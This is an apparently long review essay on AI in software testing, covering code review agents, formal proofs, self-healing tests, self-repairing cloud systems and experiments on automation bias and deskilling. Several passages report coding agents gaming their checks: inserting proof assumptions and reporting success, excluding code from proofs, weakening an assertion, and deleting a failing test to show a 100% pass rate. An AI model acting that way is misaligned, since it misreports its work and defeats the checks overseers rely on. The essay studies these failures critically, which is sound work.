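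Human reviewers did worse on the bugs that Opus 5 missed than on those it found. In a sample of 100 bugs with this mix, Opus 5 would miss 28, of which human reviewers had caught 10, or 36%. They had caught 40 of the 72 that it would find, or 55%. A calculation that treats human and AI misses as independent will therefore overestimate how many bugs they catch together.

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. These figures don't measure human skill, because the researchers drew half of the tasks from bugs that humans had caught, which fixed the human score at 50%. They add that their search found similar numbers of caught and missed bugs, but those numbers depend on how they sampled and filtered. The combined score is that 50% plus the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught. In a project whose reviewers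 caught 80% of bugs before merging, the same arithmetic would give about 93%.

#### Where the agents go wrong

The models performed up to 25.5% worse on the private code than on the open-source code. In the open-source tasks, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private ones. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know the project, look in other files or run the program. This difference in how many bugs were visible accounts for about a fifth of the performance gap. Memorization may account for some of the remainder, since the models could have seen the open-source bugs and their fixes during training, but not the private code.

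Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of steps.

The models failed in some cases because they relied on what the programmer had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not match its intended behavior as given in the description and a code comment, yet every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. Both mistakes are similar to generating a test that takes its expected value from the program.

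Human reviewers were better than the agents at noticing hard-to-maintain code, but worse at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies could leave review entirely to AI only for narrow, low-stakes changes. For anything more serious, they want an accountable person to make the final decision.

### Proofs that depend on the right specification

Tests and reviews sample a program's behaviour, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Someone has to write a specification in a formal language that a computer can process, and then a proof that the program meets it. A checking program then verifies the proof. This used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. Language models can now write many of the proofs, and nobody has to trust the model's reasoning because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

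*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. The figure was 44.2% for Verus, which works with the widely used language Rust, and 26.8% for Lean, which requires far more detailed proofs. A company using a single model would do worse. GPT-5 was the best model on both Verus, at 30.9%, and Lean, at 17.9%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

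Newer systems score higher, but on different problems. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 74.1% on Verina, a set of Lean problems, using Claude 4.5 Opus and counting successful disproofs as well as proofs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cites 54.0% for a specialised system, Goedel-Code-Prover, which only had to write proofs for programs that another model had written and people had checked.

Getting the specification right is the harder problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out that users normally start with an informal description of what they want, so as proof-writing improves, the difficulty shifts to translating that description correctly. If the translation is wrong, the proof can be valid even though the code doesn't do what the user wanted.

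*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. In one, a charting program cut off part of a plot because it had miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each of its sides. If the specification required only that the box contain every point, the checker would accept a proof for code that produced a box a thousand times too large.

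Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the problems without a formal specification and 95.1% when the researchers supplied a correct one. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test still failed on some input. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. The usual defect in these specifications was that they defined only part of the behaviour, as in the example of the oversized box.

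Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, but also that 51% failed among the problems it resolved and 92% among those it didn't. These figures can't all describe the same set, since a 56% pass rate means only 44% failed overall. Either way, the model got the specification wrong about half the time. The correct specifications came from a process that had access to the real fix and its tests, so the rise to 95.1% shows how much a good specification helps once someone has it.

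Code can be checked against a specification, but *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes that only the user can say whether the specification is right. Testers face the same problem when they decide what result a test should expect, but fewer people can read a formal specification than an expected test result.

#### Correct proofs, faulty programs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents at secunet, a German security company, wrote encryption and communication software in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. The proof checker confirmed all 49,280 claims that the software had to satisfy, but the software still contained serious faults.

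One fault was in a program for SSH, a standard way of connecting securely to another computer. The agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. No specification covered their order, so the proofs did not check it. The opening exchange between the two computers appeared to work, and the fault appeared only when the program failed to exchange its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written SSH program. Another program encoded messages correctly at its smallest setting but wrongly at the larger ones. It passed the published test values for the smallest setting, and only the values for the larger settings revealed the fault.

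Most of these proofs showed only that the software wouldn't crash or misuse memory, which is much less than showing that it does its job. Philipp concludes that a person's main duty is to compare the specification with the published standard. That requires knowing the standard well, and the new way of working may not teach it. One program took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable one. This is a single rough comparison, but those six weeks would also have taught the junior developer a lot about the standard.

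### Systems that test their own work

An agent that writes code, tests it and reports the result can interfere with the test as well as make mistakes in the code. Some agents have passed their checks without doing the task. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove certain claims about an encryption program inserted instructions for the checker to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this. The agent later began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that outright because some exclusions are necessary, so a person has to judge each case.

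An agent that doesn't cheat can still make the same mistake in its code and its tests. To catch such mistakes, Philipp tested against things the agent hadn't produced, such as published test values and other people's software. Encryption standards come with both, but most business software has neither. For example, no independent program implements one shop's postage rules, so the only outside check is a person who knows them.

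## Self-healing tests and self-repairing systems

Changes to software keep breaking a company's existing tests, so the tests need constant upkeep. AI tools now do some of this upkeep, and others repair software while customers are using it. Both are called "self-healing", but the first kind changes the test, while the second, a self-repairing system, changes the running software or its settings.

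### How a test finds a lost button

A test that operates a website finds the button it needs to click by using a locator, a stored description such as "the element whose ID is `pay-card`". If a designer changes the ID, the test can't find the button and fails, even though customers notice no difference. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) cites an industrial study in which repairing such tests by hand took between 0.6 and 3 hours per release, depending on the kind of locator.

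Kluge and Stocco examined Similo, a published method for finding the lost element automatically. While the test still works, the tool records the button's properties, including its wording, its position and the text around it. When the locator fails, the tool compares these properties with those of every element on the new page and scores each one:

*score = sum over all properties of (weight × similarity)*

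Each similarity runs from 0 to 1. The weight is 1.5 for properties that rarely change, such as the element's type, and 0.5 for less stable ones, such as its position. The tool picks the element with the highest score, continues the test and can store the new properties for next time.

Suppose a shop's payment page has a "Pay by card" button above a "Pay by invoice" button. A test clicks the card button and checks that the customer reaches a thank-you page. A redesign gives the card button a new ID and moves it below the invoice button. The table shows scores for both buttons on six of Similo's fourteen properties, using Similo's weights and similarity values invented for this example.

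| Property | Weight | Similarity of card button | Similarity of invoice button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of element | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nearby text | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Position | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **5.40** | **4.75** |

The card button wins, so the repair is correct and saves a tester a tedious job.

Suppose that instead of a redesign, a programmer deletes the card button by mistake. The invoice button moves up into the gap and still scores 4.75, which is now the highest score on the page. The tool clicks it, the order goes through, the thank-you page appears and the test passes, even though nobody can pay by card. If the tool has also overwritten the stored locator, the test may keep clicking the invoice button after somebody restores the card button. A tester repairing the locator by hand would have opened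 the page and seen that the card button was missing.

A minimum score would prevent some of these mistakes. A threshold of 5 would have rejected the invoice button and left the test failing. But if the redesign had also turned the card button into a link, the correct element would have scored only 3.9. The tool would then have made no repair with the threshold, and clicked the invoice button without it. Kluge and Stocco describe a similar mistake on Zoom's home page, where "Join" had changed from a link to a button and Similo chose the "Sign Up Free" link instead. They point out that Similo always returns some element, so a test that has gone wrong may break much later, far from the cause. Their own version can warn developers when the best score is low.

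Similo is accurate when the element still exists. Kluge and Stocco matched elements by hand across versions of 30 home pages taken four months apart. In 2,012 cases, the usual locators had stopped working. Similo found the right element in 95.8% of these cases, and a version with better weights and comparisons found it in 98.8%. But every element in the benchmark has a counterpart on the later page, so the results don't measure how often the tool would hide a fault by clicking something else when a button has disappeared.

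The financial case is also weaker than it looks. Kluge and Stocco estimate that a company with 5,000 locators and weekly releases would spend $1.2 million to $8.6 million a year on manual repairs, and that Similo would save almost all of it. They appear to count the cost of repairing a whole release for each broken locator, which would make the estimated savings much too high.

Other tools are more restrictive. The framework in *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) searches a fixed list of names that a button might have, such as "add to bag" and "add to cart". If none matches, it fails the test step and saves a screenshot. This approach would probably have exposed the missing card button, but it would also fail the step whenever a designer chose an unlisted name.

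Parasoft Selenic, a commercial tool, shows the tester several replacement locators with a confidence score for each. *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024) calls this effective, partly because seeing the reasoning gives testers confidence in the recommended locator. But the score reflects how well a locator is likely to work, and a locator can still work on a page that has lost its card button.

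### When an agent rewrites the whole test

Similo changes only how a test finds an element, but a language model can also rewrite the expected result. Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 500 tests from 15 open-source Java projects for *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026). Each test had passed, then failed after a change to the program, then passed again once a developer updated the test.

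OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a passing version of 31% of these tests from the failure message alone. That rose to 69% when the researchers added the changed files and related code, and to 72% when they split the repair into four prompts. They also gave 27 especially hard cases to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can search the project and run tests itself. It repaired 12 on its own and 20 when the researchers supplied the same information.

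A repaired test can pass because it checks less than before. In a sample of about 380 repairs, Chen and colleagues found that only about 2% weakened the test in this way. However, they treat every code change in their benchmark as correct and every broken test as out of date, so the benchmark has no cases where a change introduces a fault and the test should keep failing.

The postage fault would be such a case. If a programmer introduced it while tidying the code, a correct test at €50 would fail. An agent told to update the test to match the new code would change the expected postage from €0 to €5, and the test would pass.

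These repairs often change a test's expected values. Chen and colleagues studied the reasoning that one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced before its successful repairs. The model updated expected values in about half of them, and its reasoning addressed the original test's purpose in a similar share. Most of these updates were presumably right, since the program had often changed on purpose, but an intended change and a bug produce much the same failure message.

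Agents can also defeat a test's purpose by changing how it runs. In one case, Codex changed a test so that it skipped the start-up routine it was meant to check and built another part of the program directly. The changed test still failed, so a developer would have had reason to look at it.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a prototype with more freedom. Its agents explored a business website, decided what to test, wrote the tests and kept repairing them until the tests passed or the agents ran out of attempts. Lee analysed 300 reports covering ten groups of tests. Seven groups eventually passed, but two of them passed by checking less. In one, the agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with a check that passes for almost any value. In the other, it deleted the test it couldn't repair, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Counting these two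 groups as failures reduces the success rate from 70% to 50%.

The evidence is ten groups from one prototype, classified by a single author, so it can't show how common this is. The difference from Chen and colleagues' 2% may be partly due to the set-up. Their models had one known test to update and could see what had changed in the code. Lee's agents tried again after each failure, up to 16 times, and judged their progress mainly by the result of the next run, which they could improve by weakening or deleting a test as surely as by repairing it.

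### How a running system repairs itself

Repairing running software used to be a job for an engineer on call, who got an alert and tried to find out what had gone wrong. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a group of AI agents that does this for a large cloud provider's network. The process has five steps:

1. An agent classifies the incident and decides whether it belongs to a category that the system may handle alone.
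2. A second agent identifies the likely cause and writes a repair plan, with conditions for success and for giving up.
3. Safety software estimates how many services and customers a failed repair could affect. If the number is too high, it blocks the repair and alerts an engineer.
4. A third agent saves the current settings and makes the change.
5. A fourth agent checks that the equipment is healthy and watches for a relapse. If the check fails, the system restores the saved settings.

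Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. Malik works for Microsoft's cloud networking division, so these are the operator's own figures, published without an incident count or an outside check. They also exclude unusual failures, which still go to engineers.

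Agents have had lower success rates when tested on a wider range of failures. For *SREGym* (2026), Clark, Su and colleagues created 90 failures in working cloud applications. Depending on the agent and model, 38% to 73% of diagnoses were correct and 40% to 79% of repairs succeeded. The agents did much worse when the cause was in the operating system or hardware than when it was in the application.

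The cause of a failure can be hard to find. In one of these failures, the researchers set requests to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, then briefly overloaded the processor. Requests timed out, and their retries kept the system overloaded after the processor had recovered. An agent has to trace the continuing overload to the retry settings, because the event that started it is already over.

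An agent can repair a failure without diagnosing it correctly. The best agent repaired 78.5% of the failures, but no agent correctly diagnosed more than 72.6%, so the best agent must have repaired some that it had not diagnosed correctly. In about 30% of cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. This may not matter to a customer whose service is running again, but an engineer who later reads the agent's explanation to learn how the system works could learn something false.

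Wrong repairs can also harm parts of the system that were working. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) reports that when a language model acted directly, the system recovered in 64% of trials, but about a quarter of the previously healthy services got worse. Limiting the model to a fixed set of actions reduced that share to 14.2%. Also rehearsing each action in an isolated environment reduced it to 5.2%, and the system recovered in 87.4% of trials. The rehearsals added about eight seconds per action, which seems worthwhile.

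A service counted as "recovered" if its response times were near normal and its error rate stayed below 1% for three checks ten seconds apart. After a restart, a service could easily pass these checks and still have a fault that fills the memory again an hour later.

Some systems go further and patch their own code, usually checking the patch by running the tests. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examined why language models failed to repair regression bugs, which are faults that a change introduces into working code. The models misdiagnosed the cause in 44% of the failures, and in another 24% the patch passed every test but was still wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that 16% of the faulty repairs it studied passed the developers' tests by fitting them too narrowly. These percentages cover only failed repairs, so they don't measure how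 often patches go wrong, but they show that self-patching relies on good tests. If a company lets one agent weaken its tests and another patch its software, it loses part of its check on the second agent.

### What people stop practising

Testers probably lose little when an agent updates button IDs for them. They lose more if it also updates expected results, because deciding whether the program or the test is wrong requires them to remember what the program should do. A failing test often prompts a tester to look up the intended behavior.

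Engineers learn how a system behaves by handling routine incidents. The first few times they restart a failing service, they can learn a lot about what depends on it and what its normal readings look like, but by the fiftieth restart they learn almost nothing. The effect of automating routine repairs therefore depends on who was doing them. An experienced engineer may mainly be spared interruptions at night, while a newcomer may lose the easiest way to start learning the job.

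Suppose an engineer would normally handle 500 incidents a year, and agents take over 90% of them. The engineer is left with 50, most of them unusual, and has had a tenth of the practice. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which the job gets harder and the person doing it is less prepared. But the engineer also has more time for each incident, and could learn more from one difficult diagnosis than from dozens of restarts.

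Malik takes the optimistic view that engineers can now concentrate on new kinds of failure and on improving the system, but gives no figures for how they spend the extra time or how well they diagnose failures. The benchmarks measure only how well agents repair systems, so none of these evaluations quantifies either the engineers' loss of practice or the benefit of their extra time.

Malik's system also depends on engineers' skill because it builds its repair procedures from records of how they resolve incidents. It finds patterns in these records and checks them against past data. This preserves knowledge that only a few senior people had. But new kinds of failure will need new procedures, and the system will have to learn these from engineers who have handled far fewer incidents than the people it first learned from.

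A company could still give testers some practice in diagnosing and repairing failures. Malik defines five levels of autonomy for agents. At the lowest, the agent only suggests a repair and a person carries it out. The levels are meant to build trust in the agents, but a company could also use the lowest one for training by hiding the agent's suggestion until the trainee has made a diagnosis.

### Qualifying the tool or checking its work

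Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a company must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it can be relied on for that particular job, and a companion standard, DO-330, explains how. A tool that could put a fault into the software needs more evidence than one that could only miss a fault. Test-repair tools can miss faults, as happened with the deleted card button, and an agent that patches code can add them.

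According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a company can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, requirements and operating environment, among other things, remain the same. If the tool changes, the company has to analyse the effects and renew the affected parts of the qualification. This would be awkward for a test agent that runs on a supplier's language model, because each new version of the model could require new evidence.

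The alternative is to have people verify the output, which avoids the cost of qualifying the tool. Safety then depends on whether those people can recognise a wrong repair. If they have lost the skill, or never had it, the company is using an unqualified tool without an effective check.

No such rule covers most business software, so each company largely decides how to control AI-made tests. Lee proposes that a person approve any repair that changes an expected result or reduces the number of tests, and that the agent hand the problem to a person after six or seven failed attempts. Every group of tests that eventually passed did so within that many attempts.

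Bajaj and Khetan (2026), in *Governance Controls for AI-Generated Test Artifacts in Autonomous Software Testing*, propose more record-keeping. Their system stores each generated test with the name of the model that made it, the time and a confidence score. It keeps a log that nobody can alter and traces where each test came from. Other software then checks the tests for errors and security problems, and rejects those with low scores or sends them to an expert. Bajaj and Khetan report that this cut "governance risk", their own measure, by 89.6%, calculated on public datasets. They don't report how well the experts judged the tests sent to them.

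Logs help people reconstruct a mistake after it is discovered, while approval can stop one earlier if the right repairs reach a person. A system that refers only low-scoring tests could miss a change from €0 to €5 postage if the tool gave it a high confidence score. Lee's rule would catch that change because the expected result is different. But it would miss the deleted card button, because neither the expected result nor the number of tests changed. To catch that, the tool would also have to show reviewers any repair that selects a button with different wording. Most people would object if they saw "Pay by card" replaced by "Pay by invoice".

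## Experiments on whether testing tools help people catch faults

A company that has people approve a tool's tests needs to know how often they will notice a wrong test. To find out, researchers have planted faults in programs and counted how many faults people find with and without a tool. They first did this with test generators more than ten years ago, and then with AI-written code reviews in 2024.

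### Higher coverage, but no more faults found

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with EvoSuite, the older generator that copies its expected values from the program. The first, originally published in 2013, had 49 participants and the second had 48. Five were working developers and nearly all the others were students.

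Participants had an hour to test a small Java class in which the researchers had planted five faults, some easier to find than others. Documentation explained what the class was supposed to do. Some participants wrote all their tests by hand. Others started from tests generated by EvoSuite and had to correct any expected value that disagreed with the documentation, so that the test would fail and expose the fault. In the second experiment, every participant used both methods, on different classes.

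The table gives averages from the second experiment, each based on 12 people. Branch coverage is the share of a program's condition outcomes that the tests exercise.

| Class | Branch coverage with EvoSuite | Branch coverage by hand | Faults found with EvoSuite (of 5) | Faults found by hand (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option (a command-line setting) | 82% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rational (a fraction) | 83% | 82% | 1.92 | 1.17 |
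| DocType (an XML document header) | 81% | 27% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| ArrayIntList (a list of whole numbers) | 79% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

EvoSuite more than quadrupled coverage of Option and tripled coverage of DocType, but none of the differences in faults found was statistically significant. In the first experiment, people testing by hand found, on average, at least as many faults as people using EvoSuite on all three classes. With groups this small, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Still, much higher coverage didn't produce a correspondingly large gain in faults found, and both groups missed most of the faults.

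The generated tests could have exposed more faults than they did. In the first experiment, EvoSuite's tests for the Option class contained inputs that would have revealed an average of three faults if participants had corrected the expected values. Participants found an average of 0.38. They did much better on the Rational class, where they found a little over two of a possible 2.9. Fraser and colleagues suggest that generated tests are harder to correct when the class is harder to understand.

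When asked afterwards, participants agreed that confirming an expected value is easier than writing one. That may be true of a single value, but they complained that EvoSuite gave them too many. Some of its inputs were also hard to judge. When testing DocType, it named the document with random strings such as "MGRFCXLD", where a person would usually choose a plausible name.

In the first experiment, a configuration error by the researchers stopped EvoSuite from loading part of the program that DocType needed, so many of the generated tests expected an error that never occurred when participants ran them. No participant identified the problem. Participants deleted some of the tests within ten minutes, but were reluctant to discard them all and start again. They ended with 15% branch coverage, compared with 24% for those who started with no tests, though each group found one fault on average.

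None of this establishes automation bias, which would require the tool to make people miss faults they could otherwise have found. The strongest evidence for it comes from the class Option, in which 20 people using EvoSuite found 7 faults across the two experiments, while 21 people working by hand found 15. But this comparison singles out the class on which the tool looked worst. The result was reversed for ArrayIntList, where people found 9 faults using EvoSuite and 1 by hand. The planted faults had broken ArrayIntList so badly that adding an item caused an immediate error. Fraser and colleagues suspect that people testing by hand couldn't work out how to use the class at all, whereas EvoSuite kept trying inputs that ran more of the code.

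Kurmaku, Enoiu and Kumrija (2022), in *Human-based Test Design versus Automated Test Generation*, reviewed 21 studies that they found by searching three databases in March 2020. Automated generation generally took less time than manual test design and achieved more coverage with fewer tests. In one study of 61 industrial control programs, it reached similar coverage to manual tests about 90% faster. But most of the studies reported that manual tests detected more faults and were easier to read.

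The difference in fault detection was not statistically significant, and few of the studies reported enough figures for their results to be combined. Kurmaku and colleagues therefore call the comparison inconclusive. Enoiu, who co-wrote the review, later cited it for the stronger claim that automated generation is less effective than experienced engineers at detecting naturally occurring faults. The review doesn't establish that claim, though it may be right.

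The review also doesn't independently confirm the EvoSuite result, because Fraser and colleagues' paper is one of the 21 it covers. Many of the other studies compare a tool's tests with a person's, whereas a company that keeps its testers wants to know how well a person does when checking the tool's tests. All 21 studies predate the language models that companies now use.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

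Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied much more experienced people in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Their 29 participants had been programming for an average of 11.4 years, and all but one were working as professional developers. They reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a to-do list and a number converter. The researchers had planted 48 problems across these programs.

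The researchers asked each participant to review three programs, each under a different condition. In one, participants worked alone. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted problem. To simulate a perfect future tool, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that it was automatically generated. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

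| Average per review, unless stated | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the "perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

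Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. GPT-4's review already included 42% of the planted problems on average, and reviewers found few of the rest. One problem missing from GPT-4's review was that a number converter used base 8 instead of base 16 when converting to hexadecimal.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review drew people's attention to the places it mentioned. The number of planted problems found is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a reviewer working alone finds 50 and the AI names 42. If their misses are independent, the reviewer should find half of the remaining 58, for a total of 71. A total of 50 would then mean that the reviewer had largely stopped looking. But if the AI names only problems the reviewer would have found anyway, the total stays at 50 even when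 the reviewer searches as carefully as before.

The locations of people's comments are better evidence. People who started from GPT-4's review reported about 50% more problems than those working alone, but their comments covered fewer different lines. People working alone also differed more from one another in where they looked. For one version of the number converter, three people working alone raised eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, while those who had GPT-4's review raised three. A company that assigns several reviewers to a change does so partly because they notice different things, and it would lose some of that benefit if they all read the same AI review first.

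Reviewers still did some searching themselves. On average, they kept 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 comments and added nearly five problems of their own. Most of these additions were not planted problems, and problems that weren't planted tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that people found alone 1.8, and the other problems that GPT-4 found 1.6. The two raters' scores agreed only loosely.

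"High-severity" here means the planted problems. From the proportions that Tufano and colleagues give, only about 14 of the 48 were faults that made the program behave wrongly. The others, such as duplicated code or comments that didn't match what the program did, made the code harder to understand or maintain. The study is therefore stronger evidence about review in general than about catching faults.

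The experiment is also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The published estimate is that reviewers had almost exactly the same odds of finding a planted problem with GPT-4's review as without it, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have done anything from about halving those odds to doubling them. A reviewer who finds 50% of the problems alone might therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the AI.

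The AI did not save time either. Reviews took longer with it on average, although this difference could be due to chance. Even people with the "perfect" review had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. They were right to check, since they had no reason to assume the review was perfect.

A much larger trial at Meta found a similar delay. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that turned a reviewer's comment into a proposed code fix. In a randomized trial in October and November 2024, showing reviewers these proposals increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. Meta withdrew the tool, then tried a version that hid each proposal from reviewers unless they chose to open it, and the delay disappeared.

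The second version may have saved time simply because fewer reviewers read the AI's code. This needn't be dangerous, since the person who wrote the change still sees the proposal and can reject it. But the trial measured time, not faults, and a company that tunes its tools only to reduce delay could remove a check that was working.

Other experiments suggest that a reviewer's attention is easy to shift even without AI. Tufano and colleagues describe one by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people, 72 of them practitioners, reviewed several files and were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. In another, Spadini and colleagues showed some of their 85 participants comments supposedly left by an earlier reviewer, which helped them find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

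AI reviewers now point to the right place more often. Scores on Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose sharply within 2026, and GPT-4 is much older than the models behind that rise. A reviewer who follows a current agent's comments will probably catch more bugs than one who followed GPT-4's. But a reviewer still has to look elsewhere to find the bugs the agent misses, and has less reason to do so after learning that the agent is usually right.

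Tufano and colleagues recommend that people see the AI's review only after they have finished their own. This saves no time, but it keeps the tool from influencing what reviewers look for and lets them practise finding problems unaided. It also produces a record of what each person found on their own, which a company could use to track reviewers' skill over time.

### Anchoring and persuasive explanations

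Psychologists would call some of the behavior in these experiments anchoring or confirmation bias. Anchoring means staying too close to a starting point, as when the EvoSuite users kept repairing tests they would have done better to discard. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a tester who assumes the program works may try only ordinary orders of €20 and €80 and take the results as proof.

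Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm used a survey and a controlled experiment to study cognitive biases among testers in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* (2024). Enoiu writes that confirmation bias and anchoring "seem to be present in practice". If so, testers had these biases before they used AI, and a tool that supplies a plausible starting point makes both more likely to affect their judgement. This would be a reason to have testers write down a few expected results before they open the generated tests.

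Explanations could make the problem better or worse. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) examines explanations that language models write for boundary tests. For the postage rule, a sentence about the €50 limit would show why a tool chose orders of €49, €50 and €51.

A model could also use the same sentence to justify a wrong answer, explaining that an order of exactly €50 "does not exceed the threshold, so standard postage applies". This sounds reasonable and is wrong only because the shop's rule is "€50 or more". Enoiu, who cites the study, asks whether engineers inspect such explanations as hypotheses or accept them as assurance.

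To test whether explanations help testers catch incorrect tests, an experiment would have to give participants a mixture of correct and incorrect tests, attach explanations for half of the participants, and count how many incorrect tests each group approves. If explanations help, the group that sees them should reject more of the incorrect tests without rejecting more of the correct ones. Asking people whether an explanation is clear or useful can't settle the question, because they would also give high ratings to a persuasive explanation of an incorrect test.

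In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers discarded some of GPT-4's comments, but the researchers had not planted false ones, so the results don't show how readily people accept bad advice. Radiology researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors incorrect AI advice.

### What one session can measure

The EvoSuite and code review experiments compare people who have a tool with people who don't, during the same few hours. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, they measure a tool's immediate effect. That effect can include automation bias or redirected attention, but deskilling takes longer. In the second EvoSuite experiment, some participants tested by hand right after using the tool for an hour, which is too short a time to lose testing skill.

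Most of the people in these experiments had also learned their skills without AI. Some of Tufano and colleagues' reviewers may never have used an automated review tool. The reviewers found 50% of the planted problems on their own, which is therefore a useful baseline for what experienced developers could do in 2024. If a similar group found only 40% unaided after several years of relying on AI reviews, that would suggest deskilling, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

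Showing deskilling would take a before-and-after comparison of far more than 29 people. Given the uncertainty in Tufano and colleagues' results, a fall from 50% to 40% could easily go unnoticed. Researchers also couldn't use years of experience in place of the first test, because reviewers with more years of programming were not detectably more likely to find a planted problem in this experiment.

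Keeping a comparison group away from AI would be difficult too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written contributions, points out that generated code, prompting and manual editing are now so intertwined that reviewers struggle to tell AI-assisted code from AI-written code. Even if people in the comparison group never use an AI reviewer, they may still regularly read AI-written code.

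That study, published in October 2026, relied on reviewers' accounts of their work and did not observe them reviewing. It calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill development among reviewers, especially junior and mid-level ones. The participants in the EvoSuite and code review experiments were students and developers, not professional testers. Professional testers might be better than either group at questioning an expected result, because that is a large part of their job. They would also lose the most practice if a tool took over that work.

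## Experiments on what developers learn and understand when AI writes the code

The EvoSuite and code review experiments counted the faults people found while they had a tool. Other researchers have taken away all or most of the tool and tested what people had learned. Their participants were mostly developers and students writing programs, not testers. But testers need many of the same abilities, such as working out what code does and why it fails.

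### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, first writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then writing a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

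The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 67%. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.010). It equals 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time.

The AI group's average score was 17 percentage points lower than the other group's, or about a quarter lower, but press reports have given the gap as 17%. They have also described the participants as mainly beginners, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for less than four years. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the gap, because it also gives it as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

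The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and some people in it spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The speed result depends on how Shen and Tamkin designed the tasks. In their last pilot study, with 20 people, AI users were clearly faster, partly because those without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The researchers then added syntax hints to the main study. Even with the hints, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

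The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for people with AI. Some of those errors taught them about Trio. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up an operation and never waits for it, and a programmer has to learn how waiting works to fix the problem. Programmers whose assistant writes correct code the first time don't see the warning, so they miss the lesson. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare types of question.

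### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

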